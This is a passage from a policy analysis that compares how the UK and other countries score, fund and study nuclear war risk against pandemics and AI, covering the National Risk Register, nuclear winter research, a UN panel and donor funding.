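The bands for deaths and cost come from the UK government's *National Risk Register* (2023). They probably still apply in the 2026 edition, for which Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* gives the same upper limit of 200 deaths for a score of 3. Besides deaths and cost, the impact score covers essential services, public behaviour, security, the environment and international relations.

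For malicious risks, risk owners weigh an attacker's intent and capability against the target's vulnerability. This method suits a terrorist plot but is harder to apply to a war that starts by mistake, because neither government may have intended to fight.

### The nuclear war in the register

The only nuclear war scenario with public scores is a "nuclear miscalculation", in which one state misreads another's intentions and launches a nuclear strike. The 2023 edition of the UK government's National Risk Register described a miscalculation "not involving the UK". The *National Risk Register 2025* (2025) added "or its allies", and the 2026 guide keeps that wording. Britain's allies include the United States and France, so the scenario excludes any war between Russia and NATO. A war between India and Pakistan would fit it.

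| Edition | Miscalculation, likelihood | Miscalculation, impact | Pandemic, likelihood | Pandemic, impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5–25% (score 4) | 4 | 5–25% (score 4) | 5 |
| 2025 | 5–25% (score 4) | 4 | 5–25% (score 4) | 5 |
| 2026 | 1–5% (score 3) | 4 | 5–25% (score 4) | 5 |

So in 2023 the government considered a nuclear miscalculation abroad about as likely as a pandemic. By July 2026 it had moved the miscalculation down one likelihood band, even though India and Pakistan had fought in 2025 and New START had expired. The guide's account of what has changed since the last edition doesn't mention the move. The estimated likelihood could have fallen only slightly, since a drop from 5.1 to 4.9 per cent would be enough to change bands, or it could have fallen a great deal.

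The 2023 score was surprisingly high when converted to an annual rate. The rate depends on whether a miscalculated strike counts as malicious, since someone would order it deliberately but only because of an error. If it does, the score covers two years, and 5 to 25 per cent means about 2.5 to 13 per cent a year. If it does not, the score covers five years and means 1 to 5.6 per cent a year. In the 2024 survey by Williams and colleagues, the median expert put the chance that any country would use a nuclear weapon because it wrongly believed it was under attack at about 0.2 per cent a year. Even the lowest annual rate implied by the 2023 score is about five times that, although its scenario excludes wars involving Britain.

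The 2026 band works out at 0.5 to 2.5 per cent a year if it covers two years, or 0.2 to 1 per cent a year if it covers five. That is much easier to reconcile with outside estimates, so the new score may be more accurate. But without the reasoning behind either score, nobody outside government can tell whether officials corrected an earlier mistake, changed their method or decided that the world had become safer.

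The government has also changed its description of the war. In 2023 it wrote that there "would be famine", caused by fallout and the effect on the climate, and that basic food prices in Britain would rise dramatically. The 2025 edition contains neither statement. It says instead that the effects would depend on the weapon's yield, the location and the local population, and it adds possible tension among British communities with ties to the region. Its table of key changes doesn't list the removal of the famine prediction, although the government says the table leaves out minor edits made for clarity.

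Officials may have had a good reason to drop "would be famine", which was too confident given that a limited war might put little soot into the stratosphere, as the Los Alamos simulations suggest. But "could be famine" would have been accurate, and the new text gives local planners no reason to think about food. The impact score stayed at 4, so either the famine had contributed little to it or nobody recalculated it.

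Even the 2023 edition didn't include a plan for food alongside the warning. It listed the capabilities Britain would need: staff who can monitor radiation, humanitarian aid, and border officials ready for more refugees. Britain imports roughly 40 per cent of its food and disposed of its Cold War food stockpiles in the 1990s.

### What short horizons do to the score

A war with a small annual probability can get the lowest likelihood score and still be a serious danger over a lifetime. If the chance of a nuclear war is 0.1 per cent a year, the chance over two years is 0.1999 per cent (1 − 0.999²), just under the 0.2 per cent limit of the lowest band. Over a century, the same annual chance comes to 9.5 per cent.

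The next table applies the scale to some of the annual estimates discussed earlier, as if each described a risk in the register.

| Annual chance | Over two years | Over five years | Over a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% (superforecasters, over 10 million deaths) | 0.10%, score 1 | 0.25%, score 2 | 4.9% |
| 0.1% (illustration) | 0.20%, score 1 | 0.50%, score 2 | 9.5% |
| 0.24% (experts, over 10 million deaths) | 0.48%, score 2 | 1.2%, score 3 | 21% |
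| 1.2% (Laplace's rule, any nuclear war) | 2.4%, score 3 | 5.9%, score 4 | 70% |

In every row, treating the war as malicious lowers its score by one. Two-year and five-year scores are therefore not quite comparable, although the government puts both on one chart for comparison.

A short period makes sense for an emergency planner, who must decide what to buy this year and cannot forecast terrorist plots for 2080. But the lowest band has no lower limit. An attack with a 0.19 per cent chance over two years scores the same as one with a one-in-a-billion chance, though a government should clearly spend much more on preventing the likelier one.

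### No ceiling on deaths

The top impact band has the opposite problem, because it has no upper limit. Any event that kills more than 1,000 people in Britain scores 5 for deaths. The limits of the lower bands rise about fivefold from one band to the next. If the scale continued this way, a sixth band would run from about 5,000 to 25,000 deaths. The 2023 edition's pandemic, which could kill up to 840,000 people, would fall in the ninth band, and a nuclear attack that killed most of Britain's 69 million people would fall in the eleventh.

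On the actual scale both score 5, so only the likelihood score separates them. Suppose that the pandemic has a 15 per cent chance over five years, and that a nuclear attack killing 40 million people in Britain has a 0.5 per cent chance:

pandemic: 0.15 × 840,000 = 126,000 expected deaths

nuclear attack: 0.005 × 40 million = 200,000 expected deaths

The attack would cause more expected deaths than the pandemic but would score only 2 for likelihood, while the pandemic would score 4. The attack's probability and death toll are invented, but the problem would arise with any rare and extremely destructive event.

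Excluding highly unlikely extremes removes more of the risk. Suppose a limited nuclear war has a 1 per cent chance and would kill 50 million people worldwide, while a full exchange has a 0.1 per cent chance and would kill five billion. The limited war accounts for 500,000 expected deaths and the full exchange for five million. An assessor who excluded the full exchange as too unlikely would leave out about 90 per cent of the expected deaths.

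The scores also focus mainly on harm inside Britain, even when the event happens elsewhere. The smallest war between India and Pakistan that Xia and colleagues modelled would kill 27 million people before any famine. In the 2026 register, a nuclear miscalculation scores 4 for impact and 3 for likelihood, the same as heatwaves and flooding from rivers, the sea and heavy rain.

The government designed the register to help emergency services, councils and companies in Britain prepare for the common consequences of many risks, such as mass casualties or a loss of power. These organisations have little use for an estimate of deaths abroad, so it would be unfair to conclude from the register that British officials think a nuclear war in Asia is no worse than a flood in Yorkshire. The government's guide also lists nuclear miscalculation among the most significant risks. But a minister deciding how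 much to spend on preventing nuclear war needs an estimate of deaths worldwide, which the register doesn't include.

Common plans also work less well for a nuclear attack. Plans for a regional power cut or a chemical accident usually assume that the rest of the country can send help, but after an attack on several cities, neighbouring regions might need help themselves.

### The secret scenario

In the online version of the 2023 register, a footnote to the Cabinet Office's *Conventional attack on the UK mainland or overseas territories* says that officials hold a separate scenario for a nuclear attack on the British mainland or overseas interests "at a higher classification". The 2025 edition repeats the footnote, but the 2026 guide says only that the register doesn't publish or individually list some highly sensitive areas.

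Local planners have acknowledged the risk more openly. The London Fire Brigade's *Summary of Changes to High and Very High London Risk Register* (2025) lists a state nuclear attack first and rates it "Very High", unchanged from the year before. A nuclear attack on a city by a non-state group has the same rating, as do more than 20 other risks, including drought and fires in purpose-built high-rise flats. A London official therefore can't use the rating to judge how much more attention a nuclear attack deserves than these other risks.

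One obvious reason for secrecy is that a detailed scenario might show an enemy which targets Britain expects to lose, or how long its emergency services could keep working. A published probability could also cause trouble with allies, or suggest that ministers doubted their own deterrent. But these reasons apply much less to an estimate of how many people in Britain would starve after a war elsewhere. They also don't prevent the government from describing its methods, as it already does for other malicious risks.

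The classified scenario may cover nuclear winter, the loss of food imports or the months after an attack, but the public can't tell. Because it is secret, few climate scientists or agricultural economists can check it. This matters because the disputes over soot and famine show how much estimates of these effects depend on assumptions outside military planners' usual expertise.

### AI and pandemics in the British system

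Britain assesses AI differently. The register covers acute risks, which are events that need an emergency response. The UK government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, first published in July 2025, covers 26 chronic risks, which slowly wear down the economy, security or way of life. These include climate change, antibiotic resistance and "impacts from use and capability" of AI, but not nuclear war.

The government does not score chronic risks for likelihood and impact because it thinks such scores work poorly for continuous problems that affect many systems. Its analysts instead use workshops and scenarios to explore how a risk could develop. This approach is reasonable for gradual effects of AI, such as job losses, but a poor fit for a loss of control over an AI system, which could happen suddenly and would need an emergency response.

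In February 2026 an MP asked whether the next register would include such loss-of-control scenarios. The Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, didn't promise that it would, but replied that the 2025 register mentions AI as a chronic risk and that the science and technology department's own AI risk register includes loss of control. The guide to the July 2026 edition still describes AI as a chronic risk, while noting that it can make cyberattacks faster and easier.

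Britain's public documents don't contain enough scores to compare its official view of pandemics, nuclear war and loss of control over AI, so the three could rank in any order. The government has published scores for a catastrophic pandemic, but its published scores for nuclear war cover only a limited conflict elsewhere. Loss of control over AI appears in a departmental register but has no score in the national one.

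The arrangement does help in considering AI and nuclear war together, because risk owners must show how chronic risks, including AI, could worsen their risks when they update them. The department that owns nuclear miscalculation should therefore have to consider what happens if another country's AI reports a missile attack that isn't real. The public text doesn't show whether it has done so, and the 2025 edition did not mention AI in its description of the scenario.

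Pandemics get an extra public assessment. In June 2026 UKHSA, the government's health security agency, published its first assessment of health risks over the next five years. It ranked respiratory infections with pandemic potential as the greatest risk. The government says it has also held the largest pandemic exercise in the country's history. These steps followed Covid-19, which killed more than 200,000 people in Britain. The official probability of a pandemic is plausible. Samotsvety counts four pandemics in a century, which would imply about an 18 per cent chance of one in any five years, well inside the register's band.

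### New Zealand and a distant war

New Zealand has no nuclear weapons and is an unlikely target, so its researchers have mostly studied what would happen after a war on the other side of the world. Britain's public scenario concerns a similar question, but New Zealand's researchers have studied food and trade in much more depth.

In 1987 the New Zealand Planning Council, a government advisory body, published the first large study, *New Zealand After Nuclear War*. Its funding came from compensation that France had paid for sinking the Greenpeace ship *Rainbow Warrior* in Auckland harbour. The researchers assumed that no bombs fell on New Zealand, and found that losing imports of fuel, medicine and machinery would still put the country in serious trouble.

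In 2023 Nick Wilson, Marnie Prickett and Matt Boyd returned to the food supply in the *New Zealand Medical Journal*. They calculated that the country's main food exports contained about 3.9 times as much energy as all New Zealanders eat. In their most severe nuclear winter, production fell by 61 per cent:

3.9 × 0.39 = 1.5

The food New Zealand now exports would then still be enough to feed its people one and a half times over, not counting food already grown for the home market. Most of the exports are dairy, so the diet would be monotonous, but few other countries could feed themselves so easily. Boyd and Wilson had reached a similar result in 2022, when they compared 38 island countries as places to survive a loss of sunlight and found Australia and New Zealand near the top.

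The calculation counts food that farmers could produce if they had the supplies they needed. New Zealand closed its only oil refinery in 2022, and its farms also depend on imported fertiliser, spare parts and seed. Milk spoils quickly if tankers can't collect it or dairies can't dry it. If fuel shortages kept half the remaining export food from reaching anyone, the figure would fall from 1.5 to about 0.76, and New Zealand would also need the food grown for its home market. Together, these supplies would probably still prevent famine, but with far less to spare.

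Stocks of diesel and the ability to make fuel domestically might therefore save more lives in New Zealand than stocks of food. A country can also learn a lot about how a distant war would affect it using only data on its own farms, ports and imports, without estimating how likely the war is or seeing anyone's war plans.

The New Zealand government has traditionally kept its full national risk register confidential, so outsiders can't easily tell what effects it expects a distant nuclear war to have. Most of the detailed public work has come from academics and a small charity-funded project, which can't make ministries use it.

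### Switzerland and Finland

Switzerland also publishes a national risk analysis, and some of its methods avoid the problems with the British scales. In the 2020 edition, the Federal Office for Civil Protection described hazards at three levels of severity (significant, major and extreme). For the major level, it estimated the combined damage from deaths, economic losses and other harm in Swiss francs. A disaster that does ten times as much damage as another therefore appears ten times as large, whereas in Britain both might score 5. A long electricity shortage and a pandemic were among the largest risks.

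The Swiss analysts estimate how often natural disasters and accidents happen, but for deliberate acts they estimate only plausibility and put the results on a separate chart. This avoids false precision but makes it harder to compare an attack with a flood. Britain uses a single chart, which risks false precision but is more useful if the scores are sound. The Swiss analysts also convert deaths to francs, which is contentious because someone must decide what a life is worth.

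Switzerland differs more in what it has built. Swiss law has required shelter places for residents since the 1960s, and the country now has about nine million places, roughly one per person. Finland has about 50,500 shelters, with room for some 4.8 million of its 5.6 million people. Both governments started building without an agreed probability of nuclear war because they judged war likely enough, and its consequences bad enough, to justify the cost.

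Shelters would protect many people during the first days of fallout, but they would not help in a famine lasting years, when stored food would matter more. Swiss companies must keep stocks of staples such as grain, rice, sugar and cooking oil, usually enough for three or four months, and Finland's emergency supply agency keeps at least six months' worth of grain.

How long a grain stock lasts depends on how much of its harvest and imports a country loses. Six months of grain would cover a 25 per cent shortfall for two years, which might be enough after a small regional war. It would cover a 90 per cent shortfall for less than seven months, while sunlight could take about ten years to recover from the largest war. These reserves are a serious defence against a trade disruption or a mild nuclear winter, but they would only briefly delay hunger in a severe one. Both countries built them largely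 for wars and blockades in general, and they would also help in a pandemic or a volcanic winter.

Sweden has concentrated on telling people what to do. In November 2024 it began sending households a new edition of its booklet on crises and war, which advises them on taking shelter from a nuclear attack and tells them that radiation falls sharply after a few days. Staying indoors for two days requires very little and could save many lives, but only if people know before the attack that they should do it.

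### The World Health Organization's studies

International organisations have more reason than individual governments to estimate deaths worldwide, and in the 1980s the World Health Organization (WHO) produced one of the first global estimates. Its committee of medical scientists published a report in 1984 and a second edition in 1987. In the committee's largest scenario, a war using about 10,000 megatons, more than a billion people would die and about as many would be injured. The committee concluded that no health service could cope and that the only effective medical response was to prevent the war.

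Global Issues' *A High-Level Panel of Scientists to Review Deadly Threats from Nuclear Weapons* (2025) cites the 1987 edition alongside a UN statement that one large weapon could release as much explosive energy as all the conventional weapons used in past wars. Such comparisons show the weapons' size but are a poor guide to deaths. The 10,000-megaton scenario is about four times the combined yield of today's American and Russian arsenals, so the WHO's totals need updating before anyone applies them to a war in the 2020s.

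In 1993 WHO's member states asked the International Court of Justice whether using nuclear weapons would break international law. In 1996 the court declined to answer because it considered the question outside WHO's responsibilities, although it answered a similar request from the UN General Assembly. WHO could still study the health effects, but it did little further work on them for many years. In May 2025 the World Health Assembly, where member states vote, asked WHO to update its earlier studies.

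### The UN panel

The UN's last full study of the climatic and other global effects of nuclear war dates from 1988. In 2024 Ireland and New Zealand proposed a new one. Supporters writing for Common Dreams before the vote pointed out that since 1988 the world's population had grown, economies had come to depend more on one another, and climate models had improved. They also noted how little anyone knew about the effects of even a limited nuclear war on finance, energy and migration.

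The General Assembly's disarmament committee approved the proposal in November 2024. UNA-UK, a British charity that supports the UN, reports that 144 countries voted for it, including China and eight members of NATO. Britain, France and Russia voted against, and the United States abstained. The full Assembly adopted the resolution on 24 December.

Britain argued that the terrible consequences of nuclear war were already well known, and it objected to the cost to a UN short of money. It was right about the consequences in broad terms, but published estimates of soot and famine still differ too much for a government to work out how much food to store. Britain's own position wasn't settled either, since the confident statement about famine disappeared from the register two months after the committee's vote, though nothing suggests that the two events were connected.

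The three opponents probably also objected because campaigners could use the panel's findings against their policies of deterrence. All three reject the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, whose supporters rely heavily on evidence of humanitarian harm. China's vote shows that a nuclear-armed state does not have to see a scientific study as a threat, although China loses little by supporting one while its arsenal is much smaller than America's or Russia's.

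A UN panel must examine the physical and social effects of a nuclear war locally, regionally and across the planet, over days, weeks and decades, according to *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*, a page from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). These include effects on climate, farming, public health and the world economy, as well as fallout, which the US Congress left out of its request to the National Academies. The UN Secretary-General appointed the panel's 21 members in July 2025, after countries nominated some and others applied through a public call. They serve as individuals rather than for their governments.

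The panel first met on 4 and 5 September 2025, according to The Nation Thailand's *UN Nuclear war panel launched with Hibakusha as deputy chair* (2025). The Mexican physicist Ana María Cetto chairs it, and one of her deputies is Masao Tomonaga, a doctor who survived the bombing of Nagasaki. The Japan Times reports that he hopes to show through science that a nuclear war "would annihilate the human race".

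That remark could damage the panel's credibility, because it states a conclusion before the work has begun, and most researchers who have studied the question think extinction unlikely. But Tomonaga is one of 21 members, and not all the others come from the disarmament movement. New India Abroad's *Indian-origin scientist joins UN panel to assess nuclear war impact* reports that the panel includes Manvendra Dubey, an atmospheric scientist at Los Alamos. His laboratory produced the most serious challenge to the nuclear winter estimates. If he and the scientists who expect severe cooling endorsed the same range for soot, their agreement would be more persuasive than another paper from either side.

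On 30 April 2026 the panel consulted outsiders at a meeting at UN headquarters, held during a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Human Rights Now's *Report on the Side Event at the 2026 NPT Review Conference II* (2026) describes requests for regular contact with outside experts and for a larger role for affected communities and younger researchers. Participants also hoped the findings would help with measures to reduce risk and with disarmament talks. The panel had sessions scheduled in Geneva for September, according to UNODA's *Independent Scientific Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War* (2026).

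The panel's report is due at the General Assembly's 82nd session, which opens in September 2027. Two years is enough time to review existing studies and perhaps to have several teams simulate the same war with their models. It is probably too short to survey the fuel in dozens of cities or to burn enough test buildings to determine how much soot they produce. The panel must also identify areas for further research. A list of such measurements, showing how much each could reduce uncertainty, may be more useful to governments than a new estimate of deaths.

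Its mandate doesn't cover how likely a nuclear war is. This makes agreement easier, because estimating a probability would involve judging the policies of particular governments, but even a very good report won't give assessors everything they need. A country such as New Zealand could use it to plan for a distant war, but British officials comparing nuclear war with a pandemic would still have to estimate the probability of war themselves.

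## Measuring how much attention nuclear risk receives

Four measures help to show whether nuclear risk is neglected beside pandemics and AI: government money, public bodies, research and private donations.

### Government money

The nine nuclear-armed states spent about $118.8 billion on their nuclear weapons in 2025, $16.8 billion more than the year before, according to *Premeditated* (2026), an annual report by the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN). The United States spent $69.2 billion, more than the other eight combined.

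ICAN campaigns against nuclear weapons, but it uses official figures where they exist. China publishes no reliable figure, so ICAN assumes that nuclear weapons take 4 per cent of China's military budget. If the true share were 8 per cent, the world total for nuclear weapons spending would rise by about 11 per cent. That would hardly affect a comparison with AI safety spending, where the gap is more than a hundredfold.

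The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) maintains American warheads and works to stop nuclear weapons and materials from spreading, so its budget shows how spending on weapons compares with spending on prevention. The Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026) reports that the agency requested $27.4 billion for warheads in the 2027 budget year, 35 per cent more than in the regular 2026 budget. It requested $2.39 billion for nonproliferation and counterterrorism, a rise of 1 per cent. The request gives warheads 11.5 times as much money as nonproliferation and counterterrorism, up from about 8 times in 2025, based on the 2025 amounts in NNSA's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification*.

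Even the $2.39 billion overstates the effort to prevent a war between nuclear powers, because much of it goes towards keeping nuclear material away from terrorists and smugglers. The request raises funding for counterterrorism and emergency response by 29 per cent and cuts funding for the nonproliferation programmes by 10 per cent, though NNSA attributes part of the cut to extra money left over from 2026. The nonproliferation and arms control programme would get $214 million, less than 1 per cent of the amount for warheads. It develops ways to verify treaties, but it also reviews exports and helps monitor Iran.

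These figures leave out the State Department's spending on the diplomats who would negotiate a treaty. They also aren't final, because Congress may change the request. In mid-2026 a House committee proposed giving NNSA $5.7 billion less than requested.

Spending on civil preparation for nuclear war is harder to measure because most of it is part of general emergency budgets. A grain reserve could help after a flood or a war, and nobody can say what share of its cost counts as nuclear preparation. Public research on the effects of nuclear war has come mainly from single projects, such as the 2024 RAND assessment and the 2025 National Academies review, which have no annual budgets to compare with spending on other risks.

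### Britain's spending on the three dangers

Britain allows a closer comparison because figures exist for all three dangers in one country.

| Spending | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | About £9.5 billion | 2025 |
| National biosecurity centres | £1.83 billion | Several years |
| Health protection under the pandemic strategy | About £1 billion | Current spending review |
| AI Security Institute | £60 million a year | 2026/27 to 2029/30 |

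The nuclear figure is ICAN's estimate of $12.6 billion, converted to pounds, which is about 14 per cent of British military spending. The pandemic strategy was published in March 2026 and runs to 2030. The £1 billion is for the current spending review period, according to the minister's statement on Parallel Parliament (2026), a website that reproduces parliamentary records. The figure for biosecurity centres comes from Defence Online's report on the government's resilience plans. The budget figure for the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, comes from DSIT, the science and technology department.

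If the £1 billion covers three years, that is about £330 million a year, more than five times the AI institute's budget. But pandemic spending also covers natural outbreaks, and the UK Government's *UK Biological Security Strategy implementation report* (2026) lists a new vaccine factory and wastewater monitoring for disease. The AI figure understates total spending on AI safety, because companies also pay for their own research.

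Britain doesn't appear to publish a separate figure for civil preparation for nuclear war, but it is doing more to prepare for war in general. Defence Online reports that in 2027 the government will hold its largest home defence exercise in decades, involving ministers and hundreds of officials. It is also revising the "War Books", secret plans for responding to direct threats to the country, which it last updated in 2004. The exercise will test "hybrid" attacks, which mix methods such as cyberattacks and sabotage. Practice at running the country under attack could also be useful in a nuclear crisis, but officials wouldn't learn from it how to feed people for several years afterwards.

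Nuclear weapons get far more government money than pandemic preparedness or AI safety. Funding for nuclear prevention also compares fairly well with funding for AI safety. The $214 million American programme alone would be more than double the British AI institute's budget of roughly $80 million. The neglected areas are the public study of what a nuclear war would do and planning for its aftermath.

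### Treaties, inspectors and ministries

Many institutions work on nuclear risk, which suggests that the world doesn't ignore it. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has been in force since 1970. The International Atomic Energy Agency sends inspectors to check that countries aren't diverting civilian nuclear material into bombs, and another organisation in Vienna runs about 300 stations that can detect nuclear tests. According to ICAN, 99 states have signed, ratified or acceded to the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. Defence and foreign ministries in all the nuclear-armed states employ people who have spent their careers on the subject.

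Pandemics have a comparable network, with the World Health Organization, national health agencies and a pandemic agreement that WHO's members adopted in 2025. AI has a much smaller one. Britain founded its AI institute only in 2023, and no treaty lets inspectors enter a laboratory that is training a dangerous model.

Most of the nuclear institutions have narrow mandates, though. The international inspectors mainly watch countries that don't have nuclear weapons. American and Russian inspectors stopped visiting each other's bases under New START in 2020, before the treaty expired. None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined the ban treaty. The UN panel on the effects of nuclear war is temporary, with a report due in 2027, and the National Academies committee had finished its work by 2025.

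Britain's AI institute is small, but it has planned funding until 2030 and its job is to study the dangers of AI. Nuclear war has no obvious public equivalent. Weapons laboratories and defence ministries may do similar work in secret, but that would be of little use to an agriculture ministry or a country without nuclear weapons. Far more institutions work on nuclear risk than on AI risk, though few are responsible for studying what would happen if deterrence failed.

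### What a count of the research can show

The most systematic count of research on extreme risks found no distinct body of work on nuclear war. For *The state of global catastrophic risk research*, Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025) searched OpenAlex, a free catalogue of academic literature, for documents containing "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk", and got 3,437 results in July 2024. The field's annual output had grown from around 10 documents in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023.

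The researchers then grouped the documents by their reference lists, a method called bibliographic coupling. Two papers count as similar if they cite the same works, and a shared reference counts for more if few other papers in the collection cite it. A book that only two papers cite adds 1/2 to the strength of the link between them, while a book that 100 papers cite adds 1/100 to the link between any two of them. A computer program sorted the linked papers into clusters, and the researchers read titles and abstracts to discard irrelevant papers, such as those that used "existential risk" for a patient's illness.

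Ten clusters remained, containing work on:

- the field's founding texts
- AI
- climate change
- governance
- pandemics
- transhumanism (the use of technology to change human beings)
- food security and resilience
- risk management
- reasoning about risk
- emerging biotechnology

AI received the most emphasis, followed closely by climate change. Only a few nuclear papers shared references with the rest. One of them argued that 100 warheads would be enough for any state to deter an attack.

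This is weaker evidence of neglect than it seems, because the search was almost bound to miss most nuclear research. A historian of the Cuban missile crisis or a specialist in submarine deterrence has no reason to use either search phrase. Even if the specialist did use one, the paper would probably cite other work on strategy rather than Toby Ord, so the clustering could leave it out. Jehn and colleagues acknowledge that nuclear research is decades older than the study of global catastrophic risk, and they name the main recent papers on nuclear winter and famine as work that their search missed. Asteroids and ecosystem collapse have no cluster either, although scientists have long studied both.

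The catalogue undercounts AI research for a different reason. Many researchers publish technical work on AI safety on websites it doesn't cover, such as the Alignment Forum. The count therefore can't show whether there is more research worldwide on AI risk or on nuclear risk.

A study of the UN's digital library, cited by Jehn and colleagues, found almost the opposite, with 69 per cent of the mentions of existential hazards concerning nuclear war. That figure is also skewed, in this case towards nuclear war, because disarmament has been one of the UN's main tasks since its foundation.

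The count shows that researchers who compare extreme risks write fairly little about nuclear war, and that researchers who study nuclear war seldom compare it with other extreme risks. A minister's adviser who read only the comparative work would learn a lot about AI but not much about nuclear war. That could make nuclear war seem less important in advice on extreme risks, even though security studies remains a large field.

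### The decline of nuclear winter research

Research on nuclear winter is a better measure of attention because it deals directly with the consequences of nuclear war, and finding it doesn't depend on a fashionable phrase. In *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?*, Scouras, Ice and Proper (2024) tried to collect every study up to 2020 that modelled the whole path from soot to climate, along with a selection of policy papers. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, which does a lot of work for the US government, published the report.

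In the 1980s, governments took a strong interest. More than 25 researchers in the United States, the Soviet Union, West Germany and Australia produced 11 comprehensive studies in about eight years. US funding came from the Defense Nuclear Agency, the Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation. Congress held several hearings, ordered the Pentagon to review the science and its policy implications, and then asked for the review to be redone.

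The number of publications peaked soon after the first study in 1983, and by 1987 it had fallen to one or two a year. From 1994 to 2006 there were almost none. Nobody disproved the main finding during that time, and the United States and Russia still had thousands of warheads.

When nuclear winter research resumed in 2007, its funding came from different sources. The National Science Foundation supported some of the early work through grants that weren't specifically for nuclear winter. Later funders included a task force in the Swiss foreign ministry, a Swedish doctors' group opposed to nuclear weapons, and Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker. Scouras and colleagues found no congressional hearings on the newer studies and no visible interest from the governments of India or Pakistan, although most of the studies describe a hypothetical war between those two countries.

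The American government still supported some research. NNSA paid for the Los Alamos and Livermore simulations, and Congress commissioned the National Academies review, although Scouras and colleagues thought the review reflected the interest of a few members rather than of Congress as a whole. They didn't look for classified studies, so they can show only that publicly visible interest declined. Counting papers also has limits, since scientists may learn more from one modern simulation than from several run in 1984.

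The field was never large, producing only 11 major studies in its busiest years, and it then almost disappeared for over a decade. Scouras and colleagues recommend a sustained research programme with open results. They would prefer federal funding, partly because a government is more likely to accept findings it has paid for. That seems right, especially as several private funders want disarmament, and sceptical officials can use this as a reason to ignore the results. Scouras and colleagues also warn that governments could use further research as an excuse to delay decisions.

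Of the kinds of research considered here, public work on the effects of nuclear war is the most plausibly neglected. The case for calling work on deterrence and arms control neglected is much weaker.

### Private money after MacArthur

Private donors matter more in this field than their budgets suggest, because they pay for independent research that a defence ministry might not want. The MacArthur Foundation, an American charity, was one of the largest donors for many years. According to Ruhl's 2023 guide for Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, MacArthur's decision to leave the field reduced total philanthropic funding to about $30 million a year. Ruhl notes that the film *Oppenheimer* cost more than three times as much. At the 2025 rate, the nuclear-armed states spend $30 million on their nuclear weapons in a little over two hours.

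Other donors filled only part of the gap. The Carnegie Corporation of New York and the Ploughshares Fund continued to make grants, and Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, hired staff to work on nuclear policy. The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022 removed another possible source of funding, since its founders had promised large sums for work on extreme risks. The $30 million estimate is now more than three years old, and the expiry of New START may have raised or lowered funding since then.

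AI safety probably gets more private money than nuclear risk. Open Philanthropy alone gave it roughly $50 million in 2023, and AI has become far more prominent since then. Pandemic work can also draw on very large health charities such as the Gates Foundation and the Wellcome Trust, although most of their money goes to existing diseases. Donors define these fields differently, so an exact ranking is impossible. But nuclear risk work lost one of its main funders and had about $30 million left, which is too little private money for a danger that could kill billions.

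### The case for limiting a war after it starts

Ruhl thinks donors particularly neglect work on what happens after the first nuclear explosion, which he calls "right of boom". This includes work on controlling escalation, limiting a war and ending it. For example, a donor could fund research on hotlines that would still work after several warheads had exploded.

He argues from the fact that harm grows faster than the size of the war. A war with 100 times as many warheads could do far more than 100 times the damage if it also caused a nuclear winter or brought down civilisation. Most of the expected harm therefore comes from the largest wars, and some of those would begin with only one or two explosions.

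Suppose the chance that someone uses a nuclear weapon is 1 per cent a year, and that 10 per cent of such cases grow into a war that kills five billion people:

0.01 × 0.10 × 5 billion = 5 million expected deaths a year

Cutting the chance of escalation from 10 to 9 per cent would save 500,000 expected lives a year, as would cutting the chance of first use from 1 to 0.9 per cent. If nearly all the existing money goes to preventing first use, the next dollar may achieve more if spent on preventing escalation. Matthew Gentzel of Longview, who reviewed the guide, agrees that prevention is relatively well covered within the field.

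Nobody knows whether these measures would work, and they might do harm. A leader who believed a nuclear war could be kept small might be more willing to start one. In the example, if the chance of first use rose from 1 to 1.2 per cent, expected deaths would increase to 5.4 million a year even with the lower chance of escalation. A hotline seems unlikely to encourage first use, but a detailed plan for fighting a limited nuclear war could.

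Ruhl accepts that the evidence is poor for almost every nuclear policy, including disarmament, and advises donors to spread their money over several approaches. He adds that donors can achieve more by persuading governments to spend. His example is Cooperative Threat Reduction, the American programme that helped former Soviet states secure and dismantle their weapons after the Cold War. Charities drew attention to the problem early, and the American government then paid for most of the work.

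### Where nuclear risk is neglected

Neglectedness is how little money and work a problem receives relative to its size. Using the illustrative figure above of five million expected deaths a year from nuclear war, governments spend about $24,000 on nuclear weapons for each expected death, and private donors spend about $6 on reducing the risk. Whether nuclear risk seems neglected therefore depends on whether one thinks the weapons prevent nuclear war or are the source of the danger.

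Governments spend more on preventing nuclear war than on AI safety, but far less than they spend on nuclear weapons, and public study of a war's effects receives very little government money. Public bodies cover nuclear risk clearly better than AI risk and about as well as pandemics, but no permanent public body assesses the consequences of nuclear war. Nuclear strategy is a large and old research field, but nuclear winter has had few researchers and unreliable funding. Of these measures, philanthropy is the one where nuclear risk as a whole looks most neglected.

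## Why governments can neglect nuclear risk

Governments fund nuclear weapons decades in advance, but they do little public study of what a nuclear war would do and little planning for its aftermath. Officials rarely write down why they don't study something, so any explanation depends partly on inference. A good explanation has to show why governments plan for the weapons much more than for the aftermath, and why they would neglect nuclear war more than pandemics or AI. A cause that affects all three risks equally isn't enough. Much of the best evidence comes from Britain, where a parliamentary inquiry questioned officials at length about how they plan for disasters.

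### Divided ownership

Defence ministries are responsible for deterrence, but if it failed, the civil departments responsible for emergencies would have to deal with most of the consequences, despite having had no part in nuclear policy. The Defence Nuclear Organisation, the part of the Ministry of Defence that oversees Britain's nuclear weapons, lists its duties as providing deterrence, overseeing the bodies that sustain it, and advising on nuclear policy, with no mention of preparing for deterrence to fail.

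Britain names a lead department for each civil emergency risk. The UK government's *The Roles of Lead Government Departments, Devolved Administrations and Other Public Bodies* states that the lead department is not solely responsible and that the lead can change as an emergency develops. In a serious flood, for example, the environment department leads the response and the housing department leads the recovery. This arrangement works fairly well for floods because the departments get regular practice.

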